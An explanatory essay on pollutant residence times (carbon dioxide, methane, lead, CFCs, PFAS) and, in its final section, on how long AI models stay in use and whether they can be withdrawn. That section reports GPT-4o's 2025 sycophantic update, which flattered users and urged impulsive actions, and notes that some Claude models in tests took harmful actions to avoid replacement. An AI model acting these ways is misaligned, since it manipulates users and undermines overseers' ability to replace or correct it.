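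The last sink is the weathering of silicate rocks. Calcium from the rock combines with carbon dioxide and ends up as solid calcium carbonate on the sea floor:

CO₂ + CaSiO₃ → CaCO₃ + SiO₂

Only this step returns the carbon to rock, and it takes hundreds of thousands of years. Deep-sea sediments provide a rough check on that timescale. They record a large natural release of carbon about 55 million years ago, which warmed the planet abruptly, and a recovery that took perhaps 150,000 years.

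### A curve with several time scales

Joos and colleagues measured the combined effect of these sinks over the first thousand years in 15 models. They made each model follow the real rise in carbon dioxide up to 2010, held the concentration at 389 parts per million after that, and worked out what emissions this required. They then ran most of the models twice more, once with those emissions and once with the same emissions plus 100 billion tonnes of carbon released all at once in 2015, about ten years of fossil-fuel emissions at recent rates. The difference between the two runs shows how much of the extra carbon is still in the air.

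A single exponential does not fit the result, but a constant plus three exponentials fits the average of the models to within about 0.6%. If t is the time in years, the share still in the air is

f(t) = 0.2173 + 0.2240 e^(−t/394.4) + 0.2824 e^(−t/36.54) + 0.2763 e^(−t/4.304)

The four coefficients add up to 1 because all of the gas is in the air at the start. After 100 years, the constant contributes 0.217, the 394-year term 0.174, the 37-year term 0.018 and the last term almost nothing, so 41% of the gas is still in the air. After 1,000 years, only the constant and 0.018 from the 394-year term remain, or 24%.

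| Years after the release | Share still in the air | Remaining amount ÷ yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 14 years |
| 20 | 60% | 106 years |
| 100 | 41% | 430 years |
| 500 | 28% | 1,800 years |
| 1,000 | 24% | 5,200 years |

The right-hand column shows the added carbon's apparent lifetime under the one-reservoir formula, calculated from the rate of loss at that moment. For a gas that decayed at a fixed rate, this lifetime would be the same in every row. For carbon dioxide, it grows from 14 years to several thousand. Half of the added carbon dioxide is gone after 45 years, but the next quarter takes another seven centuries to disappear.

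Joos and colleagues chose the terms to fit the curve, so no term corresponds to a particular sink, and it is a coincidence that the shortest time, 4.3 years, is close to the residence time of a molecule. The constant stands for all removal too slow for the simulations to show, not for a permanent fraction, and the formula is only valid up to 1,000 years.

In the models, 41 ± 13% of the added carbon dioxide was still in the air after 100 years and 25 ± 9% after 1,000 (margins are two standard deviations). The three most detailed models ran for only the first century, so the 1,000-year figure depends on simpler ones. The IPCC's 2021 report noted that nobody had produced a new estimate of this kind since.

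The share left also depends on how much people have already emitted. A smaller share remains of a small release into pre-industrial air than of a large release today. For modest amounts, though, the effects of separate releases roughly add up, so the curve can also describe what happens when long-standing emissions stop. Suppose people emit the same amount every year for a century, then stop. According to the curve, 72% of the excess present at that point is still in the air a hundred years later, compared with 41% for a single release. The share is higher because much of the excess was already decades old when emissions stopped and had already gone through its fast early decline.

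The curve of Joos and colleagues stops long before all the carbon has left the air. Archer and colleagues estimated the average time until carbon returns to rock, assuming that 10% of the release stays in the air until silicate weathering removes it. The average is 12,000 to 14,000 years if weathering takes 100,000 years, and about 45,000 years if it takes 400,000. Most of that average comes from the last 10% of the release, since 10% of 100,000 years is 10,000 years. The average is therefore a poor guide to the other 90%, half of which leaves the air within decades.

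The belief that carbon dioxide lasts about a century comes partly from the IPCC. A table in the summary of its 1990 report gave an atmospheric lifetime of 50 to 200 years, with a warning in a footnote that no single value was possible. Archer and colleagues explain that the range covered the time the air and the ocean take to reach a balance, but not the carbon dioxide that stays in the air afterwards. The 1995 and 2001 reports lowered the bottom of the range to five years, apparently by mixing in the time it takes for individual molecules to be exchanged. The 2007 summary dropped the table.

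### Methane slows its own removal

Methane also departs from the simple formula, because it uses up the hydroxyl that destroys it, but one correction is enough. The IPCC gave it in 2001:

perturbation lifetime = lifetime ÷ (1 − s)

Here s is the percentage by which the lifetime grows when the burden grows by 1%, or in symbols s = ∂ln(lifetime) ÷ ∂ln(burden).

The formula follows from the balance of gains and losses. The yearly loss is the burden divided by the lifetime. If s is 0.23, 10% more methane lengthens the lifetime by about 2.3%, so the loss rises by about 7.7% instead of 10%. The sinks therefore remove the added methane at 77% of the normal rate, so it lasts about 1.3 times as long (1 ÷ 0.77).

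The IPCC's 2021 report puts methane's lifetime at 9.1 years and its perturbation lifetime at 11.8 years, which corresponds to s = 0.23. The 2001 report used a ratio of 1.4 between the two, or s = 0.29. The effect of a change in emissions depends on the perturbation lifetime. A permanent cut of 10 million tonnes a year would eventually lower the amount of methane in the air by 118 million tonnes, whereas a calculation using the ordinary lifetime would give only 91 million.

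The feedback can also speed up a gas's removal, as it does for nitrous oxide. Adding nitrous oxide increases the amount of nitrogen oxides in the stratosphere, which destroy ozone. More ultraviolet light then gets through and breaks up nitrous oxide faster. Here s is negative, so an added amount disappears sooner than the ordinary lifetime suggests.

A short-lived gas can have a long-lived effect. Carbon monoxide from car exhausts lasts only a few months, but it uses up hydroxyl, so methane builds up. The extra methane takes about 12 years to decay.

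Once the feedback is included, added methane declines almost exponentially. About 0.02% of it is left after a century, compared with 41% of added carbon dioxide.

### Temperature after emissions reach net zero

When people stop adding carbon dioxide, its concentration falls, but the temperature hardly does. Climate scientists use the term "zero emissions commitment" for the further change in global temperature after net zero. It counts only the effect of carbon dioxide, so it excludes the extra warming that would occur if ending coal burning removed the cooling from sulphate particles, which would happen within weeks.

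Two effects nearly cancel out. The falling concentration traps less heat, which tends to cool the surface. At the same time the ocean, which has been warming more slowly than the air and taking up heat, takes up less of it as it catches up, and this tends to warm the surface. In a simplified form,

warming = (F − N) ÷ λ

where F is the extra heat that carbon dioxide traps, N is the heat that goes into the ocean, and λ is the extra heat that the Earth sends back to space for each degree of warming. If F and N fall by the same amount, the temperature stays where it is.

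In simulations by Joos and colleagues, the extra carbon dioxide from a release of 100 billion tonnes traps about 0.37 watts per square metre after 20 years and about 0.26 after 100 years. Their best estimates of the warming at those two times are almost identical, at 0.19°C and 0.18°C. If doubling carbon dioxide eventually warms the planet by 3°C, a middling value, λ is 1.24 watts per square metre per degree. The heat going into the ocean must then have fallen from about 0.14 to 0.04 watts per square metre, which offsets nearly all of the drop in trapped heat. After 1,000 years, the warming is still 0.14°C.

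No physical law makes the two effects equal, so the balance has to be tested in models. MacDougall, Frölicher and colleagues (2020), in *Is there warming in the pipeline?*, compared 18 of them. In the main experiment, carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year until people had emitted 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, and then emissions stopped abruptly. Fifty years later, the temperature had changed by an average of −0.07°C across the models, with a range from −0.36 to +0.29°C. The average change is small compared with the roughly 2°C of warming that emissions on that scale would have caused before the stop.

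The models behind this average differ considerably. Some kept warming for decades or even millennia, while others cooled substantially. MacDougall and colleagues found that land and ocean carbon uptake both helped hold the temperature down. The opposing effect of changes in the ocean's heat uptake is hard to estimate because scientists don't know precisely how strongly those changes affect the surface.

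Results for very high emissions are less reassuring. In Koven's *Multi-century dynamics of the climate and carbon cycle*, several models simulated continued warming in the 23rd century of the high-emissions scenario, after emissions had ended. Only one model did so in a scenario where emissions first overshoot and people then remove carbon dioxide.

Past emissions alone do not lock in a great deal of further warming. That warming would follow if the concentration of carbon dioxide stayed constant, but people would have to go on emitting to keep it constant. Ricke and Caldeira (2014), in *Maximum warming occurs about one decade after a carbon dioxide emission*, combined the carbon curves of Joos and colleagues with the responses of climate models. They found that the warming from a single emission peaks after a median of 10.1 years, with a 90% range of 6.6 to 30.7 years. Avoiding a tonne of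 emissions therefore reduces warming within a decade or so, but the warming from tonnes already emitted lasts for centuries.

### What removing carbon dioxide could reverse

To lower the temperature within a human lifetime, people would have to remove carbon dioxide from the air, for example by planting forests, capturing the gas with machines and storing it underground, or spreading crushed silicate rock so that it weathers faster. In Koven's simulations, the temperature is generally proportional to total emissions since the start, even in the overshoot scenario. Removal lowers that total, so it should lower the temperature roughly in proportion. The main deviation from proportionality in the overshoot scenario comes from the zero emissions commitment.

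Returning the air to its earlier state requires removing more carbon than the excess it now holds. The ocean and the land took up carbon because the concentration in the air was high, and when it falls they give some back. If a removal acts like an emission with the sign reversed, which is reasonable for small amounts, the curve above shows how much. Suppose people emitted 100 tonnes a century ago, of which 41 are still in the air, and now remove those 41. The concentration returns to its earlier level at first, but a century later carbon from the ocean and the land has brought the excess back up to 19 tonnes. To keep the concentration at its earlier level, people would have to remove the original 100 tonnes, including the 59 that had already left the air.

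Sea level would take much longer to recover than temperature, because water expands as it warms and sea level therefore depends on the heat accumulated through the whole depth of the ocean. In models, releasing 100 billion tonnes of carbon raised the sea through this expansion alone by 1.8 centimetres after 100 years and 4.6 centimetres after 1,000, although the surface stopped warming within the first few decades. The models differ so much that the margin of error is about as large as the rise.

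Joos and colleagues also fitted curves to temperature and sea level, which we can use to estimate the effect of removing carbon dioxide late. If people removed the full 100 billion tonnes a century after emitting it, the extra warming would disappear within about ten years. A century after the removal, the sea would still be 0.7 centimetres higher, compared with 2.5 centimetres without removal. If people removed it after only 20 years, the sea would be 0.2 centimetres higher a century later. These figures leave out melting ice. Archer and colleagues count the major ice sheets among the slowest parts of the climate to respond, changing sea level over thousands of years.

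## Whether residence time decides how fast a harm reverses

Residence time decides how fast a harm reverses only if removing the pollutant from the air is the slowest step in the recovery. It is the slowest step for CFCs and, once emissions end, for carbon dioxide, but the quickest for sulphur dioxide and lead. A short residence time therefore doesn't guarantee a quick recovery, though a long one nearly always means a slow recovery, because the harm lasts at least as long as the gas is in the air. Some chemists argue that regulators should restrict very persistent substances for that reason alone.

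### A chain of five delays

Five things have to happen before a pollution harm is over:

1. Someone notices the harm and traces it to the pollutant.
2. Governments or companies stop the source.
3. The bank in old products and equipment leaks away.
4. The air clears.
5. The damaged system recovers.

The substance itself passes through the bank, the air and often a soil or a lake. If each of these loses a fixed fraction of its contents every year and passes it on to the next, the average delays add:

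average total time = τ₁ + τ₂ + τ₃ + …

The late part of the decline, however, depends almost entirely on the slowest stage. With two stages, the share of the substance that has not yet left the second one after t years is

[τ₁e^(−t/τ₁) − τ₂e^(−t/τ₂)] ÷ (τ₁ − τ₂)

The term with the shorter time dies away first, whichever stage it belongs to.

Suppose lead from car exhaust spends an average of 7 days in the air and then 29 years in a warm forest floor. The time in the air is 0.07% of the total. After 50 years, 18% of the lead is still in the forest floor. If rain took ten times as long to bring the lead down, that share would still be 18%.

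CFC-11 in old foam lasts an average of 85 years before sunlight destroys it. This is the sum of the bank's e-folding time of 33 years and the gas's atmospheric lifetime of 52 years. After 50 years, 66% of the gas is still in the foam or the air, after a century 32%, and after two centuries 5%. Residence time matters a great deal here, since halving the atmospheric lifetime to 26 years would reduce the share left after a century to 15%.

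Most CFC-11 is already in the air, so it doesn't have to escape from foam first. The expected time left, averaged over all the CFC-11 in foam and air in 2020, is about 59 years.

The time people take to notice a harm and stop its source also adds to the total, because it delays the start of the decline and lets a persistent pollutant keep building up. Cousins, Ng and colleagues (2019), in *Why is high persistence alone a major cause of concern?*, simulated this buildup in a simple model of the world's air, surface ocean and topsoil. They released four imaginary chemicals at the same constant rate, two with a half-life of 2 days and two with a half-life of 2,000 days, or 5.5 years. The short-lived ones came within 0.1% of their final level in 20 days, so another decade of emissions would have added almost nothing. The long-lived ones took 33 and 48.5 years to get that close.

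The team also ran a version in which emissions rose for ten years and then fell to zero over the next ten. The short-lived chemical declined along with emissions, while the long-lived one kept building up for more than four years after emissions started to fall.

### Which stage is slowest

The table starts on the day the source stops.

| Pollutant | Bank | Air | Damaged system | Slowest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
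| Sulphur dioxide | None | Hours to 3 days, then about a week as sulphate | Soils and lakes take decades, and some may never recover | Soil and lake recovery |
| Lead from petrol | Almost none | About a week | Decades to centuries in soil, decades in bone | Soil, or the exposed person's lifetime |
| CFC-11 | About 33 years | 52 years | Ozone follows the chlorine after a few years | Clearing the air |
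| Carbon dioxide | None | 41% of a release left after 100 years, 24% after 1,000 | Temperature hardly falls for centuries, and ice sheets take millennia | Clearing the air |

Some harms, such as haze and lung irritation from sulphur dioxide, end when the air clears, so nearly all the delay in reversing them comes before the source stops.

That delay is often long. Doctors warned US officials in 1925 that lead in petrol would poison the public, but Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, didn't stop until 2021. For CFCs, 36 years passed between the first warning about ozone in 1974 and the worldwide phase-out in 2010. Carbon dioxide emissions still continue. Kunnas (2022), in *Comment on "Outside the Safe Operating Space of the Planetary Boundary"*, notes that the physicist Gilbert Plass estimated in 1956 that doubling the gas's concentration in the atmosphere would warm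 the Earth by 3.6°C, which is within the range scientists accept today.

The delays also lengthen one another, which the simple sum leaves out. In *Boundaries, Limits, Global Threats*, Scheringer, Arp and Cousins (2026) describe how regulators of persistent chemicals wait for evidence of a significant risk, which usually appears only after years of heavy use. By then many industries depend on the chemical, so giving it up is expensive and slow. A harm that people notice ten years late may therefore end much more than ten years late.

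### Four hard cases

A pollutant that lasts two days can do harm for a century if nobody stops emitting it. Some researchers call such chemicals "pseudo-persistent" because their level in the environment never drops. Cousins and colleagues object to the term because these levels depend entirely on continuous emissions and would fall quickly after a ban. The distinction doesn't help the people breathing the pollutant, but it matters to a regulator. A regulator can use a short-lived pollutant's residence time to estimate how soon a ban would work, but not to predict whether anyone will impose one.

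A brief exposure can also cause permanent harm. In December 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas, escaped from a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India. The cloud was gone within a day, but it killed thousands of people and left many survivors with damaged lungs and eyes. Childhood lead exposure also does permanent damage, though more slowly. The average damage across a population fades only as people born later replace those who were exposed. Nearly all American toddlers of the late 1970s had too much lead in their blood, and they are now about 50, so that replacement will take several more decades.

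Capture, by contrast, can make a long-lived substance easy to control. Sulphur hexafluoride lasts for millennia in the air, but electricity companies that use it in sealed switchgear can pump it out and reuse it. Destroying CFCs is cheap while they are concentrated, and Cousins and colleagues put the cost at $4 to a little over $6 a kilogram.

Once a gas has escaped, dilution makes capture much harder. At its 2016 concentration, a kilogram of CFC-11 is spread through roughly 900,000 tonnes of air. A kilogram of carbon dioxide is spread through about a tonne and a half, which is why people can seriously propose capturing it from the open air. Cousins and colleagues conclude that clean-up of most persistent chemicals is feasible only at heavily contaminated sites. Residence time therefore has its full effect only once a substance has spread too thinly for people to collect.

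The last case is a system that crosses a threshold and doesn't come back. Lakes that receive too much phosphorus, mostly from fertiliser and sewage, can turn from clear to murky quite suddenly. The ecologists Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock published a model of this in 1999. In scaled units, with P as the phosphorus in the water, one version of it is

dP/dt = input − bP + P⁸ ÷ (1 + P⁸)

Here b is the fraction of the phosphorus that flows out or settles permanently per unit of time. The last term is the phosphorus that mud on the lake bed releases back into the water. It is tiny while P is small and rises steeply as P approaches 1.

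With b at 1, a clear lake turns murky when the input rises above 0.66. Cutting the input back to 0.65 doesn't clear it, because the mud now supplies phosphorus too. The input has to fall below 0.39. With b at 0.6, the lake turns murky at an input of 0.37, and after that even cutting the input to zero won't clear it.

The residence time of phosphorus in the water is 1 ÷ b, so the two lakes differ only in that phosphorus stays 1.7 times as long in the second. That difference alone makes the change irreversible in the second lake unless someone intervenes in another way, such as by dredging the mud. A persistent pollutant is also more likely to cross a threshold in the first place, because its level keeps rising for years after emissions begin to fall.

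### Persistence as a reason for control

Most chemical laws treat persistence as a problem only when it is combined with another property, usually toxicity or a tendency to build up in living things (bioaccumulation). Under REACH, the European Union's main chemicals law, companies have to minimise emissions of a substance that is both very persistent and very bioaccumulative, but not of one that is only very persistent.

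Cousins and colleagues propose a "P-sufficient approach", in which high persistence is enough by itself to justify regulating a chemical. As a rough guide, they suggest counting persistence as high when the half-life in air, water or soil is more than about six months. The approach covers synthetic organic chemicals but not minerals or metals. Regulators would identify the essential uses of each highly persistent chemical, such as medical uses with no alternative, and phase out the other uses first instead of banning every such chemical at once.

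Their reasoning starts from the long build-up in the model. As the level of a persistent chemical rises, it becomes more likely to cause harm, including kinds of harm nobody has thought to test for. When someone discovers the harm, a ban cannot remove what is already in the environment.

The one-reservoir formula gives an idea of how large the remaining exposure is. After a source stops, the total exposure still to come is the burden multiplied by the residence time. At a steady rate of emissions E, the burden is Eτ, so

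exposure still to come = Eτ × τ = Eτ²

The exposure that still occurs after a ban grows with the square of the chemical's residence time. In the model by Cousins and colleagues, the short-lived chemicals stayed in the system for about 3 days on average and the long-lived ones for 4 to 5 years, after counting what sinks into deep water and soil. At the same emission rate, exposure after a ban would therefore be roughly 300,000 times as great for a long-lived chemical as for a short-lived one.

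Persson, Breitholtz and colleagues (2013), in *Confronting Unknown Planetary Boundary Threats from Chemical Pollution*, named three conditions that must all hold for a chemical to threaten the whole planet. The chemical has an unknown disruptive effect, nobody discovers the effect until it is global, and the effect is not readily reversible. Poor reversibility is the condition that gives a usable warning, because laboratories can measure how slowly a chemical breaks down even when regulators don't know what effect to check for.

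CFCs met all three. In 1973 the British scientist James Lovelock, who had detected them in air far from any source, concluded that they posed "no conceivable hazard". He was right about toxicity, which was the hazard people knew to look for, but the ozone hypothesis appeared a year later.

One objection to restricting chemicals for persistence alone is that persistence does no harm by itself, as with sand. Restricting a truly inert chemical imposes costs without any benefit, and may push manufacturers towards a substitute that breaks down quickly but is more poisonous until it does. We also can't estimate from well-known cases what share of persistent chemicals are dangerous, because those cases are well known for the harm they did, and persistent chemicals that did none would attract little research. This weakens the argument of Cousins and colleagues, who infer from cases such as CFCs and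 polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), once common in electrical equipment, that further persistent chemicals will very likely cause harm too.

Kunnas makes a related complaint about later work on planetary boundaries, the limits beyond which human pressure might destabilise the Earth. Researchers argued in a 2022 study that the world had crossed the boundary for synthetic chemicals because companies introduce them faster than anyone can assess them. Kunnas answers that this measures a failure of chemical screening and doesn't show where the boundary lies, though he thinks we have probably crossed it.

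The reply to the objection is that people often discover toxicity late. Perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA), long used to make non-stick coatings, went on the market in the 1940s. Scheringer and colleagues note that an official body first classed it as a human carcinogen in 2024, 75 years later. Some harms also don't come from toxicity. Many plastics are close to harmless as chemicals, but animals swallow them or get tangled in them.

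Trifluoroacetic acid (TFA) is closer to a test. In 2019 Cousins and colleagues used it as their example of a persistent chemical with relatively low known toxicity, and said regulators should consider controlling it anyway. By 2025 German authorities had proposed classifying it as toxic to reproduction. The classification is not yet final, and one case doesn't show how often this happens, but it is the kind of outcome the P-sufficient approach predicts. TFA is already in rain and drinking water, so earlier evidence of its toxicity would have been very useful.

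On balance, the argument seems strong for uses that people could easily give up, such as stain-proofing ordinary clothes. Because the effects of wrongly allowing such a use can't be undone, it is safer to risk a needless restriction, which does little harm and can be lifted. The argument is weaker for uses where the alternative is worse or doesn't exist.

### The European dispute over PFAS

PFOA and TFA are per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS), often called "forever chemicals". PFAS have such stable carbon-fluorine bonds that they either barely break down or turn into other PFAS that barely break down. Manufacturers have made PFAS since the 1940s, and chemists found organic fluorine in human blood in 1968.

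In 2000, the American company 3M began phasing out perfluorooctane sulfonate (PFOS), an ingredient of stain repellents and fire-fighting foams. PFOS levels in people then started to fall, but in 2019 Cousins and colleagues found no clear trend in the environment or wildlife. People's bodies clear PFOS faster than soil and water do, so the pace of recovery depends on where one measures it.

The European Union is considering a restriction on all PFAS. It would cover around 14,000 substances, according to CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations*. Two committees of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) have assessed it. The risk committee, which finished in March 2026, treats PFAS as having no safe threshold, according to the regulatory news service CDX, so any release counts as potentially harmful. Linklaters' *EU universal PFAS restriction process enters its decisive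 phase* reports that this committee favours a full ban, while the socio-economic committee prefers a ban with exceptions for particular uses.

Both committees consider other hazards as well as persistence. Slides from ECHA (2026) list persistence among the confirmed hazards, along with accumulation in living things, mobility in water and certain health problems. But researchers have studied only a small number of PFAS closely. For most of the 14,000, the case for control has to rest largely on persistence and their resemblance to the few known to be toxic. The proposal is probably the closest any large jurisdiction has come to the P-sufficient approach.

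The remaining disagreement is mostly about which uses should be exempt. The socio-economic committee backed the restriction in its final opinion on 19 November 2026, and Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected date for the legislation. A ban won't stop the source everywhere if it isn't enforced. The European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026) found that a third of member states do no checks to enforce the PFAS restrictions already in chemicals law.

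Refrigerants are among the harder uses to decide on, and they show that a chemical can leave the air quickly and still cause lasting pollution. Hydrofluoroolefins are the latest replacements for CFCs. The one in most new cars lasts less than two weeks in the air, compared with about a century for CFC-12, which older cars used. The newer refrigerant does almost nothing to the ozone layer and adds very little warming. But it breaks down into trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), which rain carries into rivers and groundwater, where hardly anything breaks it down.

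## How long AI models stay in use and whether they can be withdrawn

An AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn a request into text, an image or some other output. The file doesn't decay, so how long a model lasts depends on what people do with it. While a simple pollutant has one residence time, a model has three durations, which can end years apart: how long people use it, how long its developer offers it, and how long copies of it exist.

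The people and programs that rely on a model are a stock, which grows through adoption and shrinks as they switch to other models. Copies of the model file are also a stock, with copying as the source and deletion as the sink. Access is either on or off. It lasts from the model's release until its withdrawal, which doesn't require deleting any copies.

Copies of a model resemble a pollutant most closely, because we can count them and ask how long the average copy lasts. But a copy that nobody runs does no harm, so when a harm ends usually depends on how long people keep using the model.

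Some developers keep a model's weights on their own computers and answer requests over the internet, so withdrawing the model ends all use at once. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, and can then no longer control the copies or how they are used.

### Usage lifespan in scientific research

The best measurements of how long people use a model come from science, because researchers report which models they worked with. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked 62 language models (models that produce or analyse text) through papers published up to the end of 2025. About 108,500 papers cited at least one of these models, but many did so only as background. An automatic classifier used the sentences around each citation to select the papers whose results the cited model had helped to produce, which left about 22,500.

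The study defines two durations. If u(t) is the number of papers that use a model at age t, the time to peak is the age at which u(t) is highest. The usage lifespan is the length of the unbroken period around the peak in which

u(t) ≥ θ × u_max

where θ is usually a half. Both depend only on the shape of the curve, so a model with 50 users can have the same lifespan as one with 5,000.

Yearly counts are noisy, so Trišović scaled each model's counts to make its best year equal 1, fitted a parabola to them, and took both durations from the fitted curve. A parabola that peaks at 1 and falls by b × (years from the peak)² on either side stays above half its peak for √(2/b) years. The table applies this formula to the average curves for each release year.

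| Release year | Age at peak (years) | b | Usage lifespan, √(2/b) | Release year plus age at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4.0 | 0.06 | 5.8 years | 2023.0 |
| 2020 | 3.4 | 0.08 | 5.0 years | 2023.4 |
| 2021 | 2.9 | 0.15 | 3.7 years | 2023.9 |
| 2022 | 2.0 | 0.26 | 2.8 years | 2024.0 |
| 2023 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 2.1 years | 2024.5 |

In the study's regressions, which use the 57 models with a clear rise and fall, time to peak is 27% shorter and lifespan 23% shorter with each later release year. Differences in model size don't explain the trend. Release year predicts a model's lifespan far better than its size, its design or the kind of organisation that made it.

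Trišović suggests that newer models are displacing older ones faster and faster, but notes that the data don't identify the cause. In the last column of the table, all five groups peak within about 18 months of each other, in 2023 and 2024. Another possibility, then, is that the wave of new models after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 displaced models of every age at roughly the same time. Older models would then show long lifespans simply because they were released earlier.

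Trišović checked whether the short record for recent models produces the trend. Among models with at least four years of data, time to peak still shortens by 18% a year. This makes it less likely that the short record explains the whole trend, but a single wave still could, because those older models also peaked together. Models from 2024 onwards would be a better test once they have a few years of data.

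The study provides little evidence about models that a developer can withdraw, because 53 of the 55 models in its comparison of different kinds of model had open weights. It also doesn't count researchers who use a standard tool without citing it, which probably makes older models look shorter-lived than they are. Even so, two to six years seems a reasonable estimate of how long this group of models stays in use in science.

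### What download counts can and cannot measure

Outside science, the main public record is the download counter on Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish open-weight models, but downloads are a poor measure of use. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found a disproportionate number of downloads for models from before 2023, which they attribute to old software that keeps fetching models automatically. One widely used program downloads OPT-125M, a small model that hardly anyone uses for anything else, whenever its developers test a change. Downloads can also understate use because, as Lambert and Brand (2026) point out in *The ATOM Report*, a company can download a model once and then run it for many customers.

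Longpre and colleagues deal with automatic downloads by counting a model's downloads only in the first year after its page appears. This works for comparing new models, but it leaves out the later years needed to measure how long a model stays in use.

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, instead counted the new versions that other people build from a model by training it further. They borrowed a formula that describes how scientific papers collect citations:

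versions after t months = e^(λ × Φ((ln t − μ) ÷ σ)) − 1

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The parameter μ sets how soon interest arrives, σ sets how spread out it is over time, and λ sets the final total, e^λ − 1. Under this formula, interest in a model therefore always dies out eventually, though the timing varies.

The curve fits most models reasonably well, but for some it needs implausible parameter values. It also forecasts badly. From 20 days of data, Bhandari and colleagues predicted that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, would reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. By March 2026, according to Lambert and Brand, all the leading Chinese language models together had reached only 1.15 billion, including 942 million for Alibaba's Qwen models.

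### OpenAI's rollback and the slow retirement of GPT-4o

When a developer runs a model on its own computers, it can withdraw a bad version about as fast as sulphur dioxide leaves the summer air. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one case day by day. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged them into impulsive actions.

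The update had passed the usual checks. Users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI had no specific pre-launch test for flattery. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. In its early explanation, OpenAI said that several changes had combined badly. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

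By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had seen enough complaints and usage data to act. That night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Noticing and stopping the harm took decades for leaded petrol but less than a week in total here, and that speed depended on OpenAI having kept the older version.

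Retiring GPT-4o altogether took much longer. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but brought it back for paying subscribers after users protested (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). Some users had become attached to the model. Subscribers told the company they needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

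OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o for a second time on 13 February 2026, by which time only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day. That figure probably understates demand, since people without a subscription could no longer choose the model. Business and education customers kept it inside customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Software companies can use it through OpenAI's API, the interface for other programs, until 14 January 2027.

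One withdrawal took a day and the other more than a year because of users' dependence, not for any technical reason. Nobody depended on a four-day-old update yet, whereas people had used GPT-4o since May 2024. Industries' reliance on persistent chemicals delays bans in the same way. The warm style that GPT-4o's users wanted to keep was also close to the trait that had gone wrong in April 2025.

### Retirement schedules and preserved weights

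OpenAI and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publish the dates on which they stop serving each model through their APIs. The table uses the schedules listed by OpenAI and in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* in late 2026. It counts from the date in each version's name, which is close to the release date.

| Model | Date of version | End of API access | Time on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | January 2027 | 29 months |
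| o3 | April 2025 | December 2026 | 20 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 months |
| Claude Opus 3 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 22 months |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 months |

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before withdrawing a model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, unless safety or legal compliance requires it to act sooner. It may give as little as two weeks for previews. It gave three months' notice for GPT-4o.

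No physical process determines these periods, although they slightly resemble residence times. Anthropic retires models mainly because the cost of keeping them available grows roughly in proportion to their number. If running old models became much cheaper, the same models could stay available twice as long. A regulator therefore can't use past schedules to predict how long a harmful model would stay available, but can use the residence time of sulphur dioxide to predict how soon a ban would work.

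Retiring a model also does not delete its weights. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises that the company will keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of every model it uses heavily in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons are that some users value a particular model, that researchers want to compare old models with new ones, and that in tests some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid replacement when they had no other way to object. The most speculative reason is that the models might have interests of their own.

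A retired model may still be available. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, all paying users of its chatbot can still use the model, and others can apply for access through the API. Amazon and Google also sell access to Claude models and set their own retirement dates on their platforms.

A preserved copy of a model lets a developer undo a bad update within a day and lets researchers investigate a problem that comes to light years later. But it also means that the company can reverse a withdrawal and that someone could still steal the file.

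### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

Every download of an open-weight model puts a complete, working copy on a computer that the developer doesn't control. The copy runs without contacting the developer, so the developer can't disable it by closing an account or cutting a connection, and often doesn't know who has one. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that these models "come with no undo button". A licence can forbid certain uses, but they note that such terms are often hard to enforce.

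Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, is a good test case for withdrawal because the New York company Runway removed its original page from Hugging Face in August 2024. Researchers at Stanford had already found images of child sexual abuse in a dataset used to train the model, and had identified it as the most popular one for generating explicit images. One of them had called for the withdrawal of models that could still produce abuse images. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quotes Runway describing the removal as a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained. The company didn't present it as a safety recall, and there is no sign that it tried to stop other people from sharing copies.

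Other users soon made the model available again. Hugging Face's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive* points to a file described there as "hash-identical" to the one Runway had uploaded. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and two files with the same hash can be treated as identical. The archive's stated purpose is to keep an old model available for testing and similar uses.

Many people downloaded the copies. Longpre and colleagues ranked model pages created between August 2024 and August 2025. Two pages for Stable Diffusion 1.5 received 2.4% and 1.1% of all downloads in that group. Both are almost certainly re-uploads, since the model dates from 2022. Their combined share of 3.5% was higher than the 2.8% for DeepSeek-R1, the most downloaded single page.

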